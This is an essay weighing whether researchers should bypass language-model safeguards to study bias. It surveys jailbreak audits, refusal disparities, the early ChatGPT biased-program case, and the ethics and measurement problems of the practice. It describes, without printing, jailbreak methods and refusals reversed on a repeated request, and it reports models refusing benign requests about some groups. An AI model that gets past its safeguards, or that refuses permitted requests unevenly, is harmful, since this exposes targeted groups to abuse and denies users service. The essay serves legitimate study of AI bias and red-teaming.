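# Bypassing Language Model Safeguards to Study Bias: The Case For, the Case Against and the Risk of Misuse

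## Model bias, safeguards and what it means to bypass them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, from which it learns grammar and spelling along with patterns in how people write about women, immigrants, Muslims or disabled people. Companies that release such models add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from producing certain content. Examples include training the model to refuse (decline to answer) some requests and filtering its input and output. Circumvention, also called bypassing or jailbreaking, means deliberately getting a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent.

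Some researchers bypass safeguards to study bias, which is a systematic unfair difference in how a model describes or treats social groups. Some systematic differences are not unfair. Few people would object, for example, if a model made most of the elderly characters in its stories retired. These researchers worry that safeguards can hide a model's objectionable associations from ordinary tests. Critics doubt that much can be learned about a model from its output when its safeguards are bypassed, and they worry about who else will use the methods.

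### Where the associations come from

The process is easiest to see in a very small model. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained one on 37 nineteenth-century novels by ten female authors, largely about gender, marriage, class and morality. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can name. Gender and kinship were the most stable themes across the model's layers. This pattern came from the novels, since nobody had written a rule about gender into the program.

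Commercial models train on far more text, so tracing an association back to its source is harder, but its effects are easy to see. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models sentences about a person of unstated gender and asked what gender the person was likely to be. In one condition, the sentences paired the person with a concept stereotypically linked to women, although the person did not actively engage with it. Answers of "female" rose from 14.2% in the control condition to 34.8%.

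Bias probably has sources other than the original training text. *Acmite* (2026), a paper on reducing gender bias, also lists the labels that human annotators attach to data, the pooling of people's preferences, and the later training that makes a model safer and more helpful. So the training that is supposed to suppress biased answers can also introduce bias.

### What safeguards change

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish safety training, which adjusts the model itself, from separate models that filter requests or answers. A filter leaves the underlying model unchanged, while safety training alters its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Safety training could therefore in principle remove an association altogether, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

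*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B that Meta published, one from before safety training and one from after. Both versions share the same original training text. In the explicit task, each version rated how far it agreed with a stated link between "black" and something negative. In the implicit task, it paired the words "black" and "white" with good or bad traits, guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects. Safety training cut the biased answers on the explicit task from 49.6% to 8.13%. On the implicit task, where random pairing would give 50%, the biased share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

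Their explanation is that the trained model represents "black" in an ambiguous context as a colour, so its safeguards aren't triggered. As evidence, they made a smaller Llama 3 model represent the two words as race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model is treating the words as colours, some of the 91.4% may reflect how English uses colour words and have little to do with people. When the researchers substituted names that signal race, the trained model's figure was 38.5%, below 50% rather than above it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still reproduce the association elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that safety training makes models more prejudiced in general.

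A related difficulty is that many tests count a refusal in the model's favour, although it reveals no preference. Such refusals may hide what *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) calls "silenced biases", which are explicit biases that emerge on questions the model at first refuses to answer. *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) likewise describes biases "concealed beneath surface-level safeguards". Both descriptions assume that the biases existed before anyone interfered with the model, which is one of the main points in dispute.

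### Bias in descriptions and bias in decisions

Bias in descriptions covers stereotypes and hostility in what a model writes about a group. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 recent models in ten languages. Each request fixed one attribute of the main character, such as gender or religion, and left the rest to the model. The researchers then looked for attributes that turned up together too often. Their measure, called lift, is the share of stories with attribute *b* among those about group *a*, divided by the share with *b* among all stories:

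Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*)

If 10% of all characters worked in the arts and 30% of non-binary characters did, the lift would be 3. The study kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, and a panel of 247 people rated how harmful they were. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters careers in the arts and creative industries. Each model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel considered harmful. These associations are patterns across many stories, so no single story has to look objectionable. Some of these models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a standard question-and-answer test for stereotypes.

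Bias in decisions concerns who gets the job, the loan or the hospital bed. Here the usual measure is disparity: the difference between two groups' outcome rates when everything else in the request is the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which signalled a Black or a white candidate. For each model they computed

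disparity = (share of white-named applicants advanced − share of Black-named applicants advanced) × 100

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, judged 24,024 such pairs. It advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443. In the rest, both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs don't affect the gap. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

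The result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about later models. Every model in the study from 2024 or after showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after statistical correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured. They warn against treating these results as proof of fairness, since a name is a weak signal of race and the tests could have missed smaller effects. Still, a disparity is specific to the model and test that produced it, so anyone citing one should give the date.

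### Bias in the safeguard itself

A safeguard can be an obstacle to studying bias, but it can also be biased itself. A model may refuse to insult one group but readily insult another, or answer a harmless question about one nationality but decline the same question about another. Researchers can study this bias by counting refusals for each group.

A refusal's effect on a group depends on the request. Refusing a hostile request protects the people it targets. Khorramrouz and Levy sent 32,800 hostile requests, built from 800 templates and 41 groups, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least often for groups including Americans, Canadians and the French. However, the researchers found no significant difference by gender in GPT-4o. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*,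 report that across 14 models and 16 groups, protection within a single model varied by as much as 42% depending on the group attacked.

Refusing a harmless request only withholds the service. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined how 21 models refused benign requests and complied with hostile ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of benign requests that referred to Jewish people, and another Llama model refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish. They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well against hostile requests. The most striking evidence is that Airavata, a small Indian model, complied with 8.99% of hostile requests about mental disability. Llama 3.1 8B's reported rates for various other groups ranged from 0.04% to 0.20%. Models do treat groups unevenly, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model.

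Disparity works for refusals just as it does for job applications. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone or working alongside them, and varied the person's nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1 8B refused as follows:

| Nationality in the request | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
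|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean | 60 | 43 | 71.7% |
| American | 60 | 20 | 33.3% |

The model's refusal rates for the two groups, 71.7% and 33.3%, differ by about 38 percentage points. The other two models in the study refused nothing. Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, which hides gaps like this one. Including the refusals did not help much. One of the scoring tools that Kashif and colleagues tried, a dictionary of biased words, counted polite refusals as unbiased text, so the group that the model refused more often appeared less badly treated.

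Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, found that models of that time answered otherwise identical harmful requests at different rates depending on which social group the person asking was said to belong to.

### Three testing situations

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. It is authorised when the company that provides the model employs or invites the testers. The company can then limit what the testers do and receive their findings before anyone else.

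Unauthorised testing of a hosted service is different because the model runs on the company's computers, and outsiders reach it through a chat window or an endpoint, an address to which a program can send requests. The company may log the requests, change the model from one day to the next, or close the tester's account. Proposed safe harbours would shield good-faith researchers from such consequences. Some tests with weaker safeguards, however, use settings the provider offers, which is hard to call circumvention. Google let developers turn down some of Gemini's filters, for example, and Khorramrouz and Levy used that setting.

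An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers who test one on their own computers need no account and send no forbidden requests to anyone else's service. They can also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, which the method of Himelstein and colleagues requires. But the results apply to that model without the filters a company might add, and they may not hold for the closed products that most people use. Some studies test both kinds of model. Nikeghbal and colleagues, for example, ran open models themselves and accessed closed ones through the companies' endpoints.

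### An early case

On 4 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steven Piantadosi posted a series of its answers on Twitter. Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked it to write short computer programs that judged people. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) reported that one program counted only white or Asian men as good scientists. The Intercept (2022) reported that another, meant to determine whether a person should be tortured, returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

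OpenAI had built ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests, and these examples showed that its safeguards had large gaps. They also showed something about the associations available to the model, because a request to sort scientists by race and gender doesn't specify which race and gender should rank highest.

But the request did require ChatGPT to sort people. The Story Exchange, a news site, described it as asking for a judgement based on race and gender, so the answer cannot show that ChatGPT would have brought either into an ordinary question about scientists. A handful of posted answers also cannot establish how often ChatGPT gives such answers. The Intercept's reporter tried similar requests and got erratic results. At one point ChatGPT refused to write a screening program for air travellers, saying it would be discriminatory, then wrote it when the reporter asked again. Even the content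 of the best-known answer is uncertain, since The Story Exchange describes the program as accepting only white men.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi told Alba that this put the responsibility on users and the problem called for a serious look at the system's architecture, training data and goals. Meanwhile, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to reply that race and gender were not appropriate grounds for judging a scientist. Nobody could tell from that reply whether the association was gone or the model had merely stopped expressing it.

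Supporters of letting researchers bypass safeguards argue that outsiders otherwise have to accept polite refusals from a company's model as proof that it is fair. Opponents answer that the results are hard to interpret, that gentler methods can find much of the same bias, and that the techniques also help people who want hateful output for its own sake. Others would permit the practice under certain conditions, for example if ordinary testing cannot answer the question, the work is done where it harms no one, and the researchers are careful about what they publish.

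## The case for bypassing safeguards to study bias

The main arguments for bypassing safeguards are that refusals hide what researchers are trying to measure, that safeguards sometimes fail in ordinary use, that the groups at risk deserve an independent check, and that companies shouldn't be the only examiners of their own models. The need for independent examiners is a reason to let outsiders test models, but they could do that with ordinary requests, so the case for bypassing depends mostly on how much refusals hide.

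### Refusals as missing data

Himelstein and colleagues argue that counting refusals in a model's favour creates "a false sense of fairness". They cite a finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, refused 98% of the time on BBQ. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because BBQ offers "unknown" as an answer, and "unknown" is correct for questions that give too little information.

Their own test provides stronger evidence. It has 4,800 questions, each of which asks a model which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description, such as a strong job candidate. Without intervention, Qwen 14B gave a usable answer to 12.85% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B to 92.25%. A researcher who used only ordinary requests would learn far less about Qwen's preferences than about Llama's.

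A refusal is a piece of missing data, much like a blank on a survey form. Suppose researchers send a model 1,000 requests about each of two groups and get these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 950 | 990 |
| Answers | 50 | 10 |
| Biased answers | 20 | 8 |
| Biased answers as a share of all requests | 2% | 0.8% |
| Biased answers as a share of answers | 40% | 80% |

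Group A fares worse over all requests. While the safeguards are working, someone who sends such requests will receive a biased answer 2% of the time for group A and 0.8% of the time for group B. Group B fares worse among the requests that the model answers, where 80% of answers are biased, compared with 40% for group A. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows what the model would have written in the 1,940 cases where it refused.

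To see how much is missing, let *r* be the share of requests that the model refuses, *b* the biased share of its answers, and *u* the biased share that the refused requests would have produced. If the model had answered everything, the biased share would have been

(1 − *r*) × *b* + *r* × *u*

For group A this is 0.02 + 0.95*u*, and for group B it is 0.008 + 0.99*u*. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the true figure is between 2% and 97% for A and between 0.8% and 99.8% for B. Counting refusals as fair answers means assuming that *u* is zero, while discarding them and generalising from the rest means assuming that *u* equals *b*. Neither assumption is safe, because models tend to refuse the requests that look most likely to produce something objectionable. Even if *u* were the same for both groups, A would fare worse if *u* were below 30%, and B would fare worse if it were above.

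Supporters of bypassing conclude that somebody has to get the model to answer, since *u* can't be calculated from the existing answers. But a bypass changes either the request or the model, so it gives a good estimate of *u* only if that change doesn't itself add or remove bias.

How much refusals limit the study of bias varies by model. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) had 15 OpenAI models complete short phrases about women, men and people in general. In one setting, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the requests about women and 0.59% of those about men. The researchers treat their results for women as lower bounds, reasoning that the completions they got were probably less harmful than the missing ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The missing completions could change the rate of biased text about women by at most 11.52 percentage points, so the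 available completions still provide most of the information.

Some models that interpret images refuse far more often. In *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of requests about Asian people and 49.1% of requests about Middle Eastern people, while four of the six models refused no more than 2.2% for any group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter pictures of people. It repeated each request five times under identical conditions and found that a model could refuse a request one time and comply another. Repeating requests may therefore recover some of the missing answers without a bypass, but it won't help when a model refuses every time.

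Researchers can also undercount refusals without noticing. In a second experiment, Kashif and colleagues asked models what to do in settings such as housing assistance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original search missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, so the ratio first came out at 1.15. They acknowledge that sanctions on North Korea may explain some of the refusals. They recommend that researchers report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. This would show readers how much is missing without requiring a bypass, but it would not recover the missing answers.

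### Failures in ordinary use

Nikeghbal and colleagues call jailbreaks "double-edged swords" because they also reveal weaknesses that developers can fix. They argue that people with no technical knowledge could accidentally trigger biased answers in conversation, and that researchers should find out whether a model recovers when this happens. Some models in their study gave biased answers without being jailbroken. When the researchers asked directly about negative stereotypes, a judge model (a language model that labels other models' answers) marked 35.72% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as biased.

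Biased answers can be too rare for ordinary tests to catch and still be common across a large service. This is the best reply to the argument that bypassing is unnecessary because ordinary tests should find any bias that shows up in ordinary use. Suppose a model produces a hostile answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A researcher who tries 2,000 ordinary conversations has about a 98% chance of seeing no hostile answers. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

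A researcher who deliberately looks for the conditions that cause a failure can find it much faster, but can't tell from the result how often the failure happens, since the researcher arranged the conditions. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that real users are unlikely to encounter the conversations constructed for the study, and that the results show hidden weaknesses rather than rates of occurrence. So rare failures are a good reason to stress-test a model, but a stress test can't establish that ordinary users are encountering much bias.

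### Whether hidden bias harms anyone

One objection is that a biased answer harms nobody if nobody receives it. If a safeguard reliably stops a model from describing some nationality as dishonest, it's hard to see why it matters what the model would have written without it.

One reply is that safeguards protect some groups much more reliably than others. Brito and colleagues argue that developers should ask not only whether a model is safe but "for whom it is safe". In their tests, Qwen 3 32B resisted 31% of attempts to make it produce hate speech about Black people, but only 7% and 8% of attempts aimed at people with mental and physical disabilities. A much smaller Qwen model resisted 2% overall, so the larger model's extra protection went mostly to some groups. Across the models they tested, disabled people had below-average protection in both English and Portuguese.

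However, all these figures come from deliberate attacks. They show that a malicious user could get hateful text about disabled people more easily than about Black people, which is harmful if the user publishes it, but not that disabled people receive worse answers when they use the model themselves.

Bias concealed by a chatbot's refusals may also matter because people reuse open-weight models without the original filters, and companies train them further. Himelstein and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2023) on how this training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A concealed association might then affect a tool for ranking job applicants. Himelstein and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a model could infer which group a user belongs to and give worse answers without the user knowing.

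I think the reuse argument is good for open-weight models but weaker for closed models, which people can reach only through the provider's service, with most of the safeguards in place. Even for open models, it mainly supports testing them the way people will reuse them. If a company plans to remove a model's filter and use it to rank applicants, the most informative test is to have the model rank applicants with that filter removed.

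### Independent examiners

A provider chooses which groups to test, which results to publish and how to describe them, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The people a biased model would hurt usually had no say in these choices, and a provider's assurance that its model is fair is of little use to them if nobody else can check it.

Outside researchers can help developers improve their safeguards. For *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups, aiming for what they call "safety for all". With Google's adjustable filters at a weak setting, PaLM 2 blocked 23.8% of their opening hostile requests about religious groups, 10.75% of those about nationalities and 5.41% of those about ethnic groups. Many of the ethnic groups are small minorities that a shorter list would have left out.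 The researchers informed Google, and they report that it then strengthened the safeguards. *All You Need Is S P A C E* (Dutta, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) describes a similar audit of Llama 3, this time using a jailbreak, and reports antisemitism, racism, misogyny and homophobia in the model's output.

Outsiders may hesitate to do such work if they fear legal trouble. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics told the US Copyright Office in their *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (2024) that unclear legal protection was likely to discourage good-faith research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. OpenPolicy told the office that policymakers, academics and industry experts increasingly saw a need for large-scale third-party auditing. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the office declined to recommend the copyright exemption they wanted.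 Both filings came from advocates of the exemption, and the letter's many signatures are better evidence that researchers worry about the law than that it has prevented research.

### The comparison with housing testers

Civil rights groups have long used testers, who pose as tenants or buyers to find out whether a landlord discriminates. The best-known American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Casebriefs' *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* recounts that a fair-housing organisation sent a Black tester, Coleman, and a white tester, Willis, to ask about apartments in Virginia. The company told Willis that it had vacancies but told Coleman that it had none. The Court held that Coleman could sue despite having no intention of renting. *Civil Rights* (Barth, 1982) describes the ruling as giving testers the right to sue under the Fair Housing Act when they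 receive false information about available housing.

The comparison with housing discrimination testing supports the case for bypassing in some ways. Testers deceive landlords, and many people accept this because openly asking landlords whether they discriminate would get a useless answer. Asking a chatbot whether it is prejudiced is no more informative. Testers also work in pairs that differ in one respect, and a researcher who has bypassed a model's safeguards can similarly send two requests that differ only in the group they mention.

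But Coleman asked a question that any prospective tenant would ask, and the false answer was itself the discrimination. Bypassing safeguards involves unusual requests or changes to the model, and may produce an answer that no ordinary user would get. It is more like a tester getting the landlord drunk and coaxing him into insulting Black tenants, which would be evidence of his attitudes but wouldn't show that he had turned anyone away. The nearest equivalent to Coleman and Willis's test is the kind of hiring test that Gao and colleagues ran, with identical applications under different names, and it needs no bypass.

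The legal comparison is even weaker. The ruling concerned who may sue under a particular housing law. It did not create a general right to deceive companies in the public interest, let alone to bypass their technical controls.

### The ethical justification

Even if bypassing a model's safeguards would reveal something useful, researchers still need to show that the method is acceptable. They can start by showing that the result matters to people outside the research group, for example because employers are using the model to screen applicants. Most published studies meet this public-interest condition fairly easily. Nikeghbal and colleagues say they want to inform the design of better safeguards, and Brito and colleagues used their results to train a small model that resisted attacks more often, including attacks on groups absent from the new training data.

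Proportionality is harder, because it requires researchers to compare the expected benefit with the expected harm. Khorramrouz and Levy describe a way around safeguards and acknowledge that releasing the details "carries inherent risks". They believe release is "crucial" to raise awareness and motivate developers, but they do not estimate how much it would help developers or malicious users. They also do not explain why telling the developers privately would not have been enough. Brito and colleagues released 43,961 adversarial requests and admit a "severe dual-use risk", meaning that the same material could serve harmful ends. They prohibit misuse, but this is unlikely to deter someone who already wants to produce hate speech.

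Researchers should also show that no less harmful method would answer the question. Himelstein and colleagues come closest to doing this. They made only temporary changes to the models and compared their method with jailbreaks, which they consider unsuitable because jailbreaks introduce their own biases. Their method still circumvents safeguards, because it gets models to answer questions they were trained to refuse, although the researchers insist it is "not a jailbreak or attack". It doesn't involve anyone else's service. They also state that it creates no new security risks, but they provide no analysis to support this.

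Finally, researchers have to look after the people who will read the output. Brito and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, warned their three annotators about the content, and let them skip items or stop. Khorramrouz and Levy also warned their annotators. Nikeghbal and colleagues say the labelling "posed minimal risk", but their ethics statement describes no warnings or support. Members of the groups under attack may read the papers too. Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues hid the names of targeted groups in their main text, but printed the uncensored versions in a supplement, behind a warning.

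## The case against bypassing safeguards to study bias

Even if refusals hide useful information, there are three objections to bypassing safeguards to get it. The first is that a bypass may create some of the bias it appears to uncover, which is why Himelstein and colleagues reject ordinary jailbreaks. The second is that ordinary requests find bias too. In Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, Amulya Yadav, who organised a contest to find biased answers, says that technical jailbreaks "don't reflect how real people use AI". The third is that a published bypass also works for people who want hateful text, a risk that Brito and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

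Other objections would stand even if a bypass gave a perfect reading of the model and helped nobody misuse it.

### Harm to the testers

Testers in a bias study have to read what the model writes, which may be abuse of one group after another, and they often have to think up the hostile requests as well. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that thinking up the requests makes red teaming different from content moderation, where workers review material that others have made. A red teamer plays a malicious user, gets the model to cooperate, records the result and starts again.

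Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They argue by comparison with other jobs, and some of the comparisons are a stretch, such as those with slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed people. A closer comparison is with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only through text.

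Much of the direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 content workers in 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Some workers described intrusive thoughts and "moral injury", which is distress at having acted against one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote. *AURA* also found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. But the average sleep rating was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The harm is real, but the study can't show how common it is among people who test models for bias.

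Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used clinical measures and found much worse results among content moderators. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42.1% and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. But the moderators reviewed distressing material for a living, including graphic images and videos, so the figures are a poor guide to what happens to a student who labels a few hundred offensive sentences. A more useful finding for bias researchers is that factors other than the amount of exposure also mattered. For example, moderators who thought less of their workplace culture were more depressed.

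Pendse and colleagues propose protections for red teamers that include routines for stepping out of the malicious role after a session, discussions with other testers, limits on exposure, varied assignments, and confidential support from people independent of the employer. They also want contractors to have health cover. They took these ideas from other professions and did not test them on red teamers. One red teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked working from a prepared list of requests because it was a reminder that "I didn't come up with this".

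Judge models can do much of the reading, but people still have to check a sample of the labels. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that automation could make the remaining human work easier to overlook. They also note that testers may need help even if nobody uses the therapists on offer. Researchers who hire labellers online should be especially careful, because *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers often get little or no warning about disturbing content.

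Harm to testers is a good reason to limit their exposure, but it does little to justify stopping the research. Studies that don't bypass safeguards can also expose people to upsetting material. Le Jeune and colleagues used ordinary requests, and the 247 people who rated stereotypes for them still had to read unpleasant claims about social groups. Precautions matter more with a bypass because it is likely to produce more extreme text.

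### Harm to the groups described

People who belong to a stereotyped group may be the best at recognising bias against it, but eliciting that bias from a model may also hurt them most. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans regard as inferior. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about their own group.

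The researchers measured the participants' feelings before and after the session. They report each change as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

| Measure | Change | Size of effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
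| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – |

In one study where people tried to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another was ashamed of having tried to make a chatbot call people like him inferior, even though all his attempts failed.

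Yet most participants looked back on the session positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 wanted more time. Some were proud of protecting others. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of eliciting prejudice against one's own group from the effect of reading offensive text in general. It also had no follow-up, so the distress may have passed quickly or lasted for weeks.

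Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, screened out seven who showed signs of trauma, and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. But the 20 participants could consent only for themselves, and other graduates of regional universities had no say. Dutta and colleagues released 20,000 responses from a jailbroken Llama 3 and printed samples of the abuse, and the 20 groups in their audit had no say either.

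No researcher could get consent from everyone in a group as large as women or Muslims, and a rule requiring it would also stop most ordinary research on prejudice. It's hard to see how text that a few researchers read and then delete harms members of the group. The objection about consent is much stronger against publishing the text, because that spreads new abuse. Researchers can avoid most of that harm by publishing rates and general descriptions instead.

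Involving the affected groups is a partial answer, since it gives some of their members a say in what to test and how to report it. But people who are invited only to supply insults that researchers hadn't thought of gain very little. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can become exploitative. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) report on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China and list the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers among the problems they found.

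### Comparing one model with the next

Dutta and colleagues call bias auditing "a cat-and-mouse game". They argue that once a way past the safeguards becomes widely known, developers block it in newer models and the same audit stops working. Their earlier method had worked on PaLM 2 and several other models, but Llama models did not comply with it, so they added a jailbreak to audit Llama 3. This shows that a method that works on some models can fail on others, but not that Meta blocked this one because it had been published.

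Suppose a bypass gets a model to answer 900 of 1,000 requests, and 270 of the answers are biased. The provider then blocks the bypass in its next model, which answers only 20 requests, with 6 of those answers biased. Biased answers have fallen from 27% of requests to 0.6%, yet they still make up 30% of the answers. Anyone who tries the bypass will get less hateful text, but the researcher has learned almost nothing about whether the model's associations have changed.

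Switching to a new bypass doesn't solve the problem. If the new bypass gets 900 answers from the new model and 405 of them are biased, the rate is 45%, but the increase could come from the model or from the bypass.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. They argue that a comparison makes sense if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Changing the bypass can break the first condition. The judge model can break the second even when the bypass stays the same. Let *α* be the true share of biased answers, *t* the share of biased answers that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of unbiased answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate will be

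*t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

In one of their examples, two models each misbehave exactly half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 for one model, while *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the other. A new model that differs from the old one only in writing style could therefore look less biased. Ordinary bias tests that use judge models have the same weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on attacking and defending models has become less clearly defined since it turned to language models.

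One solution is to run the new bypass on the old model as well. If it finds 45% there too, the increase came from the bypass. The Llama 3 audit shows the value of such controls. Dutta and colleagues sent the same hostile requests to Llama 3 with and without the jailbreak, and to Llama 2 without it. They report these rates of offensive text involving physical violence, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Jailbreak | Rate |
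|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | 88.67% |
| Llama 3 | No | 55.81% |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 66.03% |

The like-for-like figures are 88.67% for Llama 2 and 55.81% for Llama 3. Someone who had only the jailbroken figure for Llama 3 would underestimate the improvement. On a narrower measure, language about collective violence, Llama 3 did slightly worse than Llama 2, at 13.19% against 12.11%. The control also supports the objection that jailbreaking is unnecessary, since Llama 3 produced plenty of violent text without it.

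Researchers can run both methods on the old model only if it is still available, which they can't count on with hosted models. They could instead keep their requests private so that nobody can tailor a fix to them, but the provider may still see the requests, and other researchers can't check a secret test. The best option is for providers to give researchers stable access to versions with and without safety training, as Meta did with the Llama 3 models that Sun and colleagues compared. Without such access, the objection still holds for closed models, because a published bypass may reveal something about one version but is a poor way to track bias over several years.

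### Repairs that leave the bias in place

There is little evidence on whether published bias findings lead to lasting fixes, and the clearest case concerns image search rather than language models. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington found that image results underrepresented women in various occupations, including chief executive. Google later said it had fixed the problem.

Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), tested this claim by searching for ten occupations on Google and three other search engines, with and without an extra term such as "United States". The University of Washington reports that a Google search for "CEO" now returned a share of women in line with employment statistics, but adding "United States" brought back fewer women. Shah used the term "whack-a-mole" for this approach, which had fixed the well-known search but not a slight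 variation of it.

The 2015 researchers used ordinary searches, so narrow repairs can follow any published test. But they may be more likely to follow a bypass, because the provider can treat it as a security flaw and block it without looking into the bias. OpenAI's change to ChatGPT after Piantadosi's posts and Google's stronger safeguards after the PaLM 2 audit may likewise have only hidden the bias. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been mitigated.

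Blocking a bypass can still be worthwhile. If a model won't write abuse about an ethnic group, a malicious user has to get it elsewhere. But the block doesn't protect a job applicant whom the model ranks unfairly, because ranking applicants doesn't trigger it.

Researchers can detect a narrow repair by disclosing only part of a test. If they find a gender gap across 40 occupations, for example, they could tell the provider about 20 and retest all 40 after the repair. If the gap closes only for those 20, the provider has fixed the cases it was told about and left most of the bias. Broader repairs are also possible. Feng and Shah designed three ways of reordering search results that reduced the gender gap in their experiments, although only the search companies could deploy them.

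The objection that providers repair their models only superficially is mostly a criticism of the providers, and it doesn't make a finding less true. It does weaken the argument that publishing a bypass is justified because the developer will then make the model fairer.

### Broken terms and rewards for novelty

A researcher who bypasses a hosted model's safeguards will often break terms they accepted when opening the account. Leaving the law aside, this breaks a promise that was part of the company's reason for giving them access. The usual reply is that the company wrote the terms, wouldn't negotiate them, and benefits if nobody checks its model. That reply is reasonable from someone who was refused permission to investigate an important question, but much less convincing from someone who never asked. The objection doesn't apply if the provider agrees to the test, and it largely doesn't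 apply to open-weight models run on the researcher's own computer, unless the licence forbids the work.

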